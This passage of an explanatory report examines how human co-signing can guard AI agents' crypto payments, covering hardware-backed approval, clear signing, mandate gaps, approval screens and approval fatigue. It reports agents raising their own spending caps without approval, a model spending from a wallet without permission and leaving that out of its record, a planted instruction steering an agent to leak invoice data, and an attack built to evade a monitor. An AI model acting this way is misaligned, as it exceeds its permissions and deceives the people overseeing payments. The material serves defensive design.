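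Ledger released the instruction files and the command-line wallet on 16 July as part of Ledger Agent Stack, according to The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026) adds that the launch included tools for institutional treasury teams with policies enforced in hardware, while agent identity, general agent policies and Proof of Human were still to come. Four days later, ChannelLife Australia still described Agent Intent as planned work.

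Ledger has since shipped Agent Intent, although it describes its agent tools as being in early development in its developer documentation. Agent Policies and Proof of Human aren't listed there among the tools, and Agent Intent gives an agent a software key as its identity, rather than the hardware-anchored identity promised in the roadmap. As of December 2026, Agent Policies, Proof of Human and the hardware-anchored identity therefore still seem to be unavailable, at least to ordinary customers.

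### When a service can be sure that a human approved

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions that any approval system must meet if the agent may have taken over the user's computer. The name is short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning human approval that the agent can't remove. In the paper's tests, AI agents sometimes raised their own spending caps even though a person was supposed to approve the change.

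Their model has a human, a computer that the agent controls, and a service that carries out approved actions. A satisfactory system must accept a request that an honest human approves, and must never accept one that the human didn't see and approve.

No system can both accept genuine approvals and reject forged ones if everything between the human and the service passes through the agent's computer. Suppose a bookkeeper approves payments on a web page on that computer. The agent can simulate a bookkeeper who always agrees, give the simulation every message meant for the real one, and send its replies to the service. The service receives exactly what it would receive from a genuine approval, so it must either accept the forgery or reject genuine approvals too. A password doesn't solve the problem, because the bookkeeper would have to type it into the same computer.

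The system therefore needs something the agent can't control. This is usually a device, though a bank branch could also serve. But a trusted device isn't sufficient by itself. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a satisfactory system exists if and only if both of these hold:

- The device can show the person something the agent can't read, or the person can send the device something the agent can't forge.
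- The service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge.

The bookkeeper could use the device to approve a payment in different ways. The device could show the payment and a fresh code on a private screen, and she could type the code into her computer. The agent can't approve the payment itself because it never sees the code. She could also press a button on the device. A button press signals only approval, so this works only if the device also has a screen that the agent can't alter. A security key without a screen therefore fails, however well it protects its private key. If the device had a trusted keypad, she could enter the payment herself, and the device wouldn't need a trusted screen.

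The result assumes that the service is honest and carries out exactly what the human approved. It also treats signatures as impossible to forge, rather than calculating the chance of a forgery. The agent can still block or delay messages, so it could stop the bookkeeper's approval from arriving, though it couldn't fake one. An approval also counts even if the human gave it without paying attention.

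### Attestation and keys the owner can't copy

The link between the device and the service is easy to overlook because it must be secure when the company enrols the device, possibly months before the first suspicious payment. If the bookkeeper enrols through a computer that the agent controls, the agent can register its own key as hers, and the service would then accept the agent's signatures as the bookkeeper's.

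Attestation is the usual remedy. The device creates a key pair and returns the public key with a statement, signed by the maker, that the private key is inside a genuine device and subject to certain rules. The service checks the maker's signature before it accepts the key. A smart account that checks only payment signatures never receives such a statement. A small company can get much the same assurance by comparing the addresses in person, if the owner trusts the bookkeeper.

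Ordinary crypto keys come from a recovery phrase, a list of words that can recreate the keys if the device breaks. A bookkeeper who is tired of confirming five payments a day could enter the phrase into software that the agent controls, so that it can sign for her. The device may be genuine and its attestation accurate, but the agent would then have a copy of the key. Nobody could tell the agent's signatures from hers, so if a payment went wrong, she could blame the agent even if she had approved the payment herself.

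A service can rule this out only if the attestation also shows that the owner can't extract the key. Breckenridge and colleagues call such a key encumbered. They distinguish weak systems, which work if the human is honest, from strong ones, which also work if the human tries to hand approval to the agent.

| Device or method | Works if the owner is honest | Works if the owner tries to delegate | Main reason |
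|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a token that banks and other firms issue | Yes | Yes | It has its own screen and keypad, and the key can't leave |
| Ledger with a purpose-built approval app | Yes | Yes | It has its own screen and controls, and the key can't leave |
| Ledger with an attested key from the recovery phrase | Yes | No | The owner can copy the key |
| Security key without a screen | No | No | The agent's computer chooses what the person sees |
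| Duo Mobile, an app for approving requests by phone | No | No | The service gets no proof that the key is in a genuine app |
| World's proof-of-personhood app | No | No | The user confirms by tapping the screen, which software can imitate |
| Codes from an authenticator app, text message or email | No | No | The person types the code into the agent's computer |

Ledger's hardware could support the purpose-built app in the table, but Breckenridge and colleagues note that Ledger's existing apps don't do what that app would. An owner who signs supplier payments with an ordinary Ledger account uses a key derived from a recovery phrase, so her signature can't prove that she kept sole control of approvals.

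Even a strong system can't stop every kind of delegation. The bookkeeper could hand the device and its PIN to a colleague, and only a biometric check at each approval would prevent that. She could also build a machine to press the button. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that agents can't physically operate devices, and argue that someone who built such a machine would struggle to deny knowing about it.

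Encumbered keys also make recovery harder. The bookkeeper can use a recovery phrase to replace a lost device as well as to delegate. Without a recovery phrase, she would need to enrol a new key, which the company's 2-of-3 account allows.

### Countersign, an approval app for ordinary phones

Few bookkeepers carry a dedicated approval device, but most have a phone. Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype, Countersign, to show that an ordinary Android phone or iPhone can meet the conditions for a strong system. Its core logic takes only about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app.

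When the user enrols, the app creates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware, and the service sends a challenge that the attestation must include. On Android, the service checks Google's evidence that the key is in secure hardware, that the app is genuine, and that nobody has tampered with the operating system. On an iPhone, Apple attests to one key, and the app uses that key to authenticate a second key, which does the signing.

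To approve an action, the user reads it in the app and presents a fingerprint or face. The key then signs the exact text on the screen. Countersign uses biometrics because phone agents often use accessibility features, which can read the screen and press buttons. The biometric sensor sends its reading straight to secure hardware, so an agent can't fake a fingerprint or face by tapping the screen. The Android app also stops other apps from drawing over the approval screen. iPhones never let apps draw over each other.

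An Ethereum account could probably check signatures from a similar app, because EIP-7951 supports the type of key that both kinds of phone keep in secure hardware. An off-chain service would still have to check the attestation at enrolment. Countersign itself would need adapting, because it works with an ordinary server.

It also requires considerable trust in the phone. The operating system draws the approval screen, so an attacker who controls it could show one payment and have the key sign another. Android gives the service some evidence that the system is intact, and Countersign requests new evidence at each approval, but this can miss an attack that began after the phone last restarted. Apple's attestation doesn't show whether someone has removed the iPhone's built-in restrictions. It also can't guarantee that the hardware enforces a biometric check before the key signs, so the service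 has to trust the app to require one. An attack on an iPhone at any time after enrolment could go unnoticed.

Countersign also depends on Google's and Apple's servers for enrolment, and has no way to recover a lost key. The screen's weakness would be easier to fix, because Android once had a suitable feature called Protected Confirmation. Secure hardware drew the prompt and signed the message together with a hash of what it had displayed, so the user didn't have to trust the operating system. Google deprecated the feature because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

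## What the approver sees and what the signature commits to

A screen that the agent can't alter is of little use if the bookkeeper can't understand it. When she approves the $4,200 payment, she may sign a different one from the one she saw, because somebody has tampered with the page or her device shows data she can't read. Even if she sees exactly what she is signing, she may authorize more than she meant to, because the signed data leaves out something that matters to her, such as which invoice the money is for or when her approval expires. Better displays help with the first problem, but they can't add terms that are missing from the signed data.

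### Blind signing and the Bybit theft

The instruction to move 4,200 USDC is a string of 136 hexadecimal characters. The first eight, a9059cbb, identify the function "transfer". The next 64 hold the supplier's address, with zeros in front. The last 64 hold the amount and end in fa56ea00, which is 4,200,000,000 in decimal, because the USDC program records amounts in millionths of a dollar. Approving data like this without being able to interpret it is blind signing. In clear signing, the approver sees the same instruction in readable terms, such as "Send 4,200 USDC".

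With a Safe account, the bookkeeper signs a message whose "to" field holds the address of the USDC program, not the supplier's. The "value" field is zero because it counts only ether. The supplier's address and the $4,200 are inside a field called "data", so a wallet that simply displays the fields doesn't show her the payee or the amount in a form she would recognise.

On 21 February 2025, signers at the crypto exchange Bybit signed away control of a Safe account that required at least three signatures. Attackers had altered Safe's web page, but it still showed the signers the transaction they expected, which Communications of the ACM describes as a routine top-up of Bybit's online wallet from its offline one. According to BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026), the signers' Ledger devices received a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the account.

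Nobody has published exactly what appeared on those devices. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how MetaMask would have displayed the genuine and tampered requests. Both had the same fields, filled with similar unreadable data. The most important difference was that the "operation" field had changed from 0 to 1, which tells the account to run another program's code as if it were its own. Even a signer who noticed the change might have approved the request, because Bybit had previously made a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field. The attackers took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ETH.

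The quorum didn't help because the signers all relied on the same web page. The company's 2-of-3 account has the same weakness if the owner and the bookkeeper both judge payments by what Safe's page shows.

### How clear signing works

Translating the function's name into words would not have protected Bybit, because the attackers had named their function "transfer" and its inputs were an address and an amount of zero. Collins (2026), in *Blind Signing*, notes that developers can give a function any name, so a wallet that displays the name may be repeating an attacker's description. Numbers also need context, since 1000000 could be one dollar in USDC, a length of time or a fee.

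ERC-7730, a draft Ethereum standard that Ledger originated, lets somebody who knows a contract supply this context in a file called a descriptor. The file identifies the contract by its chain and address, and specifies each function's purpose and how to display its inputs. With a descriptor for USDC, the bookkeeper would see "Send", "4,200 USDC" and the supplier's address, or the supplier's name if her wallet has it saved.

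Bruikman announced in *Clear Signing* (2026) that an industry working group had launched an updated version of the standard on 12 May 2026, with the Ethereum Foundation hosting a public registry of descriptors. Anyone can contribute to the registry. According to Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730*, a listed descriptor isn't necessarily safe, and a false one could make a malicious payment look harmless. Auditors can therefore publish signed reviews stating that a descriptor matches its contract, and each wallet decides whose reviews to trust.

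Coverage is still incomplete. Bankless reported at the launch that more than 40 protocols, including Safe, had published descriptors. Sourcify lists Ledger, Trezor and Ambire among the wallets with working implementations. If a structured message has no matching descriptor in the registry, Ledger's signer falls back to blind signing. Software wallets decode fields only for contracts they recognise, according to ethereum.org's guide *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*. A Safe payment needs one descriptor for the Safe message and another for the transfer inside it, so the company should test a small payment on its own devices before relying on them.

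The translation may also be hard to read. Collins demonstrates his company's tool on a Safe transaction that deposits 1 USDC with a lending service. The tool correctly identifies the deposit, but gives the amount as 1000000 and the recipient as a 42-character address. A bookkeeper shown $4,200 as 4200000000 could easily miss an extra zero.

For contracts without a descriptor, Collins proposes comparing hashes under another standard, ERC-8213. The signer computes a hash of the transaction data on a separate machine and checks that her wallet displays the same one. This would reveal a swap like the one at Bybit, as long as the separate machine had the genuine data. But if the agent gave the same false payee to both the wallet and the separate machine, the hashes would match.

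Clear signing might have prevented the Bybit theft, probably by showing the signers raw data where they normally saw a transfer, rather than by translating the malicious instruction. No honest auditor would have approved a descriptor that made the attackers' contract look harmless, so the wallet would have had no translation to show. The signers would have found the raw data suspicious only if they rarely saw it, so a company that blind-signs one payment in five would not get this warning.

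### What people check

A readable screen helps only if the approver reads the right parts of it. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When signing, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few checked the expiry time or which blockchain the request was for. When asked what they trusted, 64% named familiar wallets or brands, and only 32% relied on contract data they could verify.

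Qin and Duan then showed 30 people simulated MetaMask requests. Participants agreed to sign a request from a suspicious contract 43.3% of the time, the same rate as for an ordinary spending approval. They rated an unlimited spending approval the riskiest of the eight requests, but 40% would have signed it. In a later test with 128 people, those who saw a plain-language explanation with risk warnings were better at identifying risky requests than those who saw the standard wallet screen, and reported less mental effort.

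An approver can sign the wrong payment, even one described in plain language, if she assumes it is hers. Onchain Diary's *Electrum 4.8.3* describes a recent case in the Bitcoin wallet Electrum. A malicious server replaced a user's pending payment with one to itself, and when the user tried to raise the fee, the wallet displayed the replacement for signing. Two users reported the problem, and one had lost money. The bookkeeper should therefore compare the address on her screen with one she got from the supplier, not from the agent's records. She should check the whole address, because attackers can generate addresses that share the first and last few characters of a genuine one.

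### An approval that didn't expire

A theft in April 2026 exploited a misleading request and signatures that stayed valid too long. Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, let any two of five people make administrative changes. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) concludes that attackers tricked two of them into signing transactions that handed over control, and kept the signatures until 1 April. The attackers then took about $285 million. BlockSec published this analysis two days later, before Drift had released a full account. In its initial statement, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Drift blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals".

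Solana transactions normally expire soon after someone signs them. Drift's attackers used a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody changes a number stored in a separate account. Drift replaced a member of its council on 27 March, which cancelled the signatures the attackers had collected, but they had enough new ones by 30 March. Drift also had no waiting period between approving an administrative change and carrying it out, so nobody had time to intervene.

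A clearer screen might have shown Drift's signers that they were handing over control. But even an approver who understands and agrees to a payment may assume that it will happen today or not at all. The data she signs determines whether it can still go through later.

### The gap between a mandate and a signature

A growing number of agents pay under a mandate, a signed statement of what a person has authorised the agent to buy, and within what limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates that can name a merchant, a basket of goods, a price and a deadline. If the agent pays in stablecoins, though, the only thing that decides whether the money moves is the token's contract, which knows nothing about the mandate. You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, call the difference between what the mandate allows and what the signature allows the authority gap:

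gap = Auth(*σ*) \ Auth(*M*)

Here Auth(*σ*) is the set of transaction sequences that someone holding the signature *σ* could cause, Auth(*M*) is the set that the mandate *M* allows, and the backslash removes the second set from the first. If the gap is empty, the signature enforces the mandate exactly.

The analysis covers ordinary accounts with one key, so in this example the company pays the packaging supplier from such an account, and the owner holds the key. The agent prepares a payment through x402, Coinbase's standard for payments over the web. The owner approves a mandate to pay the supplier 4,200 USDC on the Base network for invoice 88 by 5 p.m. A facilitator, a service that submits payments to the blockchain and covers the fee, is to send the payment.

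Her wallet then signs six fields: the payer, the payee, the amount, a start time, an end time and a random number that prevents anyone from using the signature twice. The USDC contract enforces all six. The signed fields don't include the invoice number or the facilitator's name, so the contract can't enforce either.

Anyone who gets hold of the signature can therefore submit it before the facilitator does, or hold it until just before 5 p.m., but they can't redirect the money or increase the amount. If they submit it first, the facilitator's attempt would fail, and the supplier might think that the company hadn't paid. If the supplier has sent two invoices for $4,200, somebody could also present the one payment as settling either of them. The supplier would catch this if it records which signature belongs to which invoice, but not if it checks only the payer's amount and its own address.

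Other ways of paying leave larger gaps. With an allowance, the owner gives a named spender the right to take up to a certain amount from her account, and the spender can send it anywhere. A permit creates an allowance by signature. Permit2, a shared contract from the crypto exchange Uniswap, holds a standing allowance from each user and moves tokens when the user signs a further message. You and colleagues compared 12 arrangements:

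| What the payer signs | Payee fixed | Total capped | Deadline holds | Submitter fixed | Tied to one order | Supplier named in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact allowance | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unlimited allowance | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Permit | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Usual x402 authorisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Authorisation that only the payee can submit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
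| Basic Permit2 transfer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Permit2 with the payee signed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Permit2 with payee, submitter and order signed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual x402 authorisation with a hash of the terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payee-only authorisation with a hash of the terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
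| MandateLock, the proposed fix | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All 12 tie the payment to one blockchain and let the payer cancel if the cancellation reaches the chain before the payment does. None is ideal for the company. The Permit2 arrangements require a standing allowance, which is usually unlimited. The payee-only authorisation requires the supplier to submit the payment and pay the fee. Coinbase's protocol and MandateLock omit the supplier's name from the signing request.

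To check the table, You and colleagues ran copies of the deployed contracts on their own machines. They generated 300 random mandates for each arrangement and tried nine kinds of violation, such as paying the wrong person or paying late. They left out two combinations that they couldn't usefully test, which left 106 combinations and 31,800 trials. Every trial came out as they had predicted. They describe the evidence as 106 checks because all 300 mandates gave the same result in each combination, so the number of trials overstates its strength.

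Between 4 May and 16 November 2026, they also sampled 26,653 USDC authorisations used in real payments on Base. Of these, 98.7% went through a route open to anyone who held the signature. Among the authorisations they could decode, the median still had 296 seconds left, so a holder could have delayed the payment by about five more minutes, and 0.6% had more than 30 days left. In a subsample, 40.1% overlapped with another authorisation that had the same payer, payee and amount, which could lead a careless supplier to confuse two invoices.

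These figures measure exposure, and You and colleagues didn't look for actual exploitation. The payments were also tiny, with a median of about half a cent and 99% under a dollar. A delay or mix-up hardly matters at that size, but it would matter if the company paid a $4,200 bill the same way.

### Putting the invoice into the signature

The simplest repair is for the wallet to replace the random number with a hash of the mandate's terms, including the invoice number. The USDC contract accepts the hash because it checks only that the payer hasn't used the same value before. The supplier computes the same hash from its own copy of the invoice and sees which bill the payment settles. This needs no new contract and keeps the supplier's address on the owner's screen, but anyone can still submit the payment.

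MandateLock also restricts who can submit the authorisation. The owner's wallet authorises payment to the MandateLock contract instead of the supplier, again with a hash of the terms in place of the random number. The facilitator sends the signature and the terms to the contract, which checks the token, the time and the facilitator's identity. The contract then hashes the terms again and uses the result to claim the payment from the USDC contract. If the facilitator has altered any term, the new hash doesn't match the one the owner signed, and the payment fails. Otherwise, MandateLock receives 4,200 USDC and forwards it to the supplier in the same transaction, leaving a public record with the hash and the invoice number.

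You et al. prove that such a signature can't be used for anything outside the mandate unless somebody forges a signature or finds two sets of terms with the same hash. In their tests, MandateLock rejected all 10,800 attempts with an altered mandate. Of the 1,200 attempts with an unaltered mandate, it accepted only the 233 made by the right submitter at the right time. MandateLock uses 25% more gas than an authorisation that only the payee can submit. The extra gas costs about $0.00018 at November prices, which the facilitator pays.

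The proof assumes that the wallet shows the owner the true mandate and computes the hash from it. It also applies only to ordinary accounts, so it doesn't cover the company's Safe account.

MandateLock fixes the signature but makes the wallet's display less informative. In a MetaMask test by You and colleagues, the wallet showed the contract's address as the payee and didn't name the supplier or the invoice. When they changed the order, only the hash on the screen changed. An owner who had learnt to check the payee would see the same unfamiliar address for every supplier. This is unavoidable with current USDC authorisations if the supplier has an ordinary account and only a separate facilitator may submit the payment.

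A wallet could solve the problem by reading the mandate, recomputing the hash and showing the supplier and invoice it covers. Until wallets do this, a small company would probably do better with the hash alone. A stranger who submits the company's payment early causes some confusion, but an owner who gets used to approving payments to an address she can't identify may eventually approve a theft.

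### Payee, total and time

The same team gives a more general test in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). A signature can comply with a mandate only if it fixes who may receive the money, limits the total, and restricts when the money can move. Showing these details on the screen isn't enough, because the contract may give them a different meaning.

A permit shows how this can happen. The request might name the packaging supplier, 4,200 USDC and a deadline of Friday, all of which match what the owner wants. But the permit names the supplier as the spender, and the deadline applies only to submitting the permit. Once someone has submitted it, the supplier, or a thief who steals the supplier's key, can send the 4,200 USDC to any address, even months later. In one test, the attacking program moved 285.09 USDC to its own address 30 days after the mandate had expired.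 You et al. suggest that a wallet should describe a $25 permit as "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

Closure is a checker that works out what a signature allows before the wallet signs it. In a test on 2,130 generated requests, 1,680 allowed some violation of the mandate. Closure rejected all of these and accepted the other 450. Of the bad requests, 265 passed both a check of the displayed fields and expiry date and a check against a list of permitted addresses. Simulating the intended payment, which many wallets do, let through 840. A permit moves no money when the wallet simulates it, so the simulation finds nothing wrong.

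The team wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, which makes a perfect score less impressive. However, a separate program that generated its own attacks found no violation in anything Closure had accepted. The requests were also artificial, and the results don't measure how often agents or merchants produce bad ones.

Closure assumes that an ordinary transfer goes through as soon as the wallet signs it. Without that assumption, an ordinary transfer fails the test too, because it has no expiry date. The company's Safe payments don't expire either, since the Safe transaction fields that Rivas and colleagues list include a serial number but no deadline. If the bookkeeper signs the $4,200 payment on Monday and the owner settles the bill by bank transfer on Wednesday, the agent could still submit the signed payment on Friday. To prevent this, the bookkeeper and the owner would have to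 use up the serial number on another transaction.

Recurring permissions need similar care, because an owner who signs a daily allowance of $1,000 for a week has authorised up to $7,000 in total, even if the screen shows only "$1,000 per day".

### Showing how the agent reached the payment

A signature could pass all of these tests and still authorize a payment to a fraudster, because the agent may have made a mistake earlier. For example, an email on Monday might lead the agent to change the packaging supplier's address in its records. On Thursday, the agent proposes a payment of $4,200 to the new address. The payee matches the records, the amount matches the invoice, and the signing screen shows nothing about Monday's email.

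*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better approval screen helps with problems like this. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, and the request looks harmless.

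Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the action's exact details. The log screen also included the user's original instructions and a chronological list of everything the agent had done. The linked summary contained the same facts as the log, but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to an auditor.

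| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that reviewers refused, was therefore 45% with the short description and about 76% with the linked summary. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the summary may have made no difference. It didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps,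 where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and the same number with the summary.

The extra 17 seconds per decision would add up to less than a minute and a half a day for the company's five large payments, or about 28 minutes for all 100. The summary also led people to refuse legitimate requests slightly more often, so some suppliers would wait longer for their money.

These results don't measure how well a bookkeeper would catch bad payments. The tasks involved email, documents and procurement, and nobody signed with a wallet. The volunteers knew little about the imaginary organisations whose agents they supervised, while a bookkeeper may know that the packaging supplier never changes its bank details. But half the requests in the study were harmful, whereas a bookkeeper might see one bad payment in a thousand, and her attention could slip.

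The summaries in the study were also always correct, so it didn't test how people respond to wrong ones. A bookkeeper who has come to rely on the summaries may well approve a payment she would have questioned after reading the log. In practice, a program would have to write the summaries from a record of what the agent did. That record can't come from the agent, which might leave out the step that matters, as OpenAI's model did when it spent from a wallet without permission. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps its own record, and it detected 107 of 120 violations. An attack designed to evade the monitor cut its detection of violations spread over several steps from 86% to 75%, and gaps in the record cut it to 64%.

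## Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention to approval requests as the requests accumulate. It is a serious problem for co-signing because a two-signature rule stops a bad payment only if the co-signer is still reading the requests when that payment arrives. The volunteers who tested approval screens for Hossain and colleagues had good reason to look for problems, but a bookkeeper may go months without seeing a bad payment.

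### Why harmless requests lead people to approve

Suppose the bookkeeper opens a request, compares it with the invoice, finds nothing wrong and approves it. If she had approved it without looking, the supplier would have received the same money a minute sooner. After a few hundred requests like this, she comes to treat pressing "Approve" as a step in making a payment rather than a decision about whether to make it.

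Security researchers described the habit of approving requests without scrutiny long before AI agents had wallets. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 finding by Felt and others that few people noticed or understood the permission screens shown during app installation, and a 2010 finding by Böhme and Köpsell that people readily accept consent requests that look like familiar boilerplate. Later work by Akhawe and Felt found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so the habit isn't inevitable.

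Bad requests are harder to catch when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), summarising research on vigilance, notes that people detect a smaller share of signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. People may also try to stop the requests. Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that users overwhelmed by prompts often grant more permissions than they should.

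### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic ran the largest recent experiment with its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, the company began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check called auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the two.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

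Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

The check stopped 800 commands that people had approved, while people stopped only six that the check had allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and both missed 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone.

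Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or didn't much care what happened in a test environment. The later drop may also partly reflect which testers were still being asked. A tester who clicks through quickly reaches 50 prompts sooner than a careful one, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

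These rates may not hold for a bookkeeper, because the testers were judging coding commands and had none of their own money or work at stake. A person who has to explain a missing $4,200 to her employer would probably do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product, has a commercial interest in people letting it run unattended, and gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment. But the gap between 14% and 89% is too large to dismiss for these reasons. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and an irreversible payment is more like those changes than like a routine command.

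### What people do in everyday work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because if 999 of every 1,000 supplier payments are sound, a perfect bookkeeper approves 99.9% of them.

By contrast, users of the same tool reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they have something they can judge. But a rejected plan may only need a different approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch problems either.

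Many users have changed their settings to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from wiped drives to leaked passwords, including 83 flaws that hadn't yet caused any demonstrated harm. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do, with a few reports in both groups. One prompt was for an ordinary-looking setup script, and approving it authorised whatever code was inside. The reports cover only failures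 that somebody chose to publish, so they can't show how often review fails or works.

Practitioners describe much the same behaviour themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. In addition, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

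In the survey, 76.6% of respondents also said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they didn't expect. A request to spend money might get similar attention if it appeared among more routine requests, but a bookkeeper who sees only payments has no such contrast.

Reviewers can check an agent's work actively and still miss a defect. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. The equivalent for the company would be a bookkeeper who opens every invoice and matches every amount, but never asks the supplier whether it has really changed its address.

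### Requests to spend money

One experiment does cover spending. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's instructions required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond the instructions, such as adding $12 of travel insurance and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

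The first group decided on every action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and sent ten to the person, including all seven that nobody had requested. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 on spending.

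| Unrequested action | Approved when people saw every action | Approved when a model chose what to send | Approved when people's own rules said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| All seven actions | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The group that saw the most requests was the most careful, the opposite of what approval fatigue would predict. But eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anybody, and the last column is not a fair comparison because it excludes people who had chosen "never", leaving the more permissive participants. No real money was involved, and Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. Participants in all three groups said they felt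 in control, so an approver's sense of control is a poor guide to what she approves.

The closest evidence on wallets is a test by Qin and Duan. Shown a screen like MetaMask's, 36.5% of participants signed an unlimited spending approval and 32.7% signed a phishing request. With plain-language explanations, the figures were 9.8% and 17.7%. (The percentages and test statistics fit a sample of 103 people, not the 128 that Qin and Duan report.) Each person saw only six requests, in random order so that fatigue wouldn't distort the comparison. The results therefore can't show how people would respond to a fiftieth request.

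No published study appears to have measured how well wallet users, or people who approve company payments made by agents, catch bad requests as the number of requests grows. More broadly, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings. Designers of co-signing wallets currently have to rely on evidence from coding and guess how much changes when the request is for money.

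### A hundred requests a day or five

If the company's account held all hundred daily payments for a second signature, the bookkeeper would reach her fiftieth request halfway through each day. If only the five daily payments above $1,000 needed her signature, she would reach it after ten working days. Nobody has shown whether attention recovers overnight, but reviewing five requests between other work is clearly a different task from reviewing a hundred in a row.

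If Anthropic's rates applied to her, she would catch a bad $4,200 payment about 17% of the time if it came among the day's first requests, and about 5% of the time if it came among the last of a hundred. Asking her about the 95 small payments would therefore make her worse at checking the five large ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues more generally that requests beyond a reviewer's capacity use up the attention needed to catch a dangerous one.

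Reducing the number of payments a person reviews doesn't make bad payments any less rare. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, regardless of size. A bookkeeper who reviews 100 payments a day sees a bad one about every ten working days. If she reviews five a day, she sees one about every 200 working days, or roughly once a year. She may be less tired when it arrives, but she will have had very little practice at spotting bad payments.

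The company could address this by occasionally planting a false request, as Anthropic's vendor did. The tests would show how often its own approvers catch false requests, and would give them a reason to keep looking. The payee should be an address the company controls, in case someone signs.

### What the remedies give up

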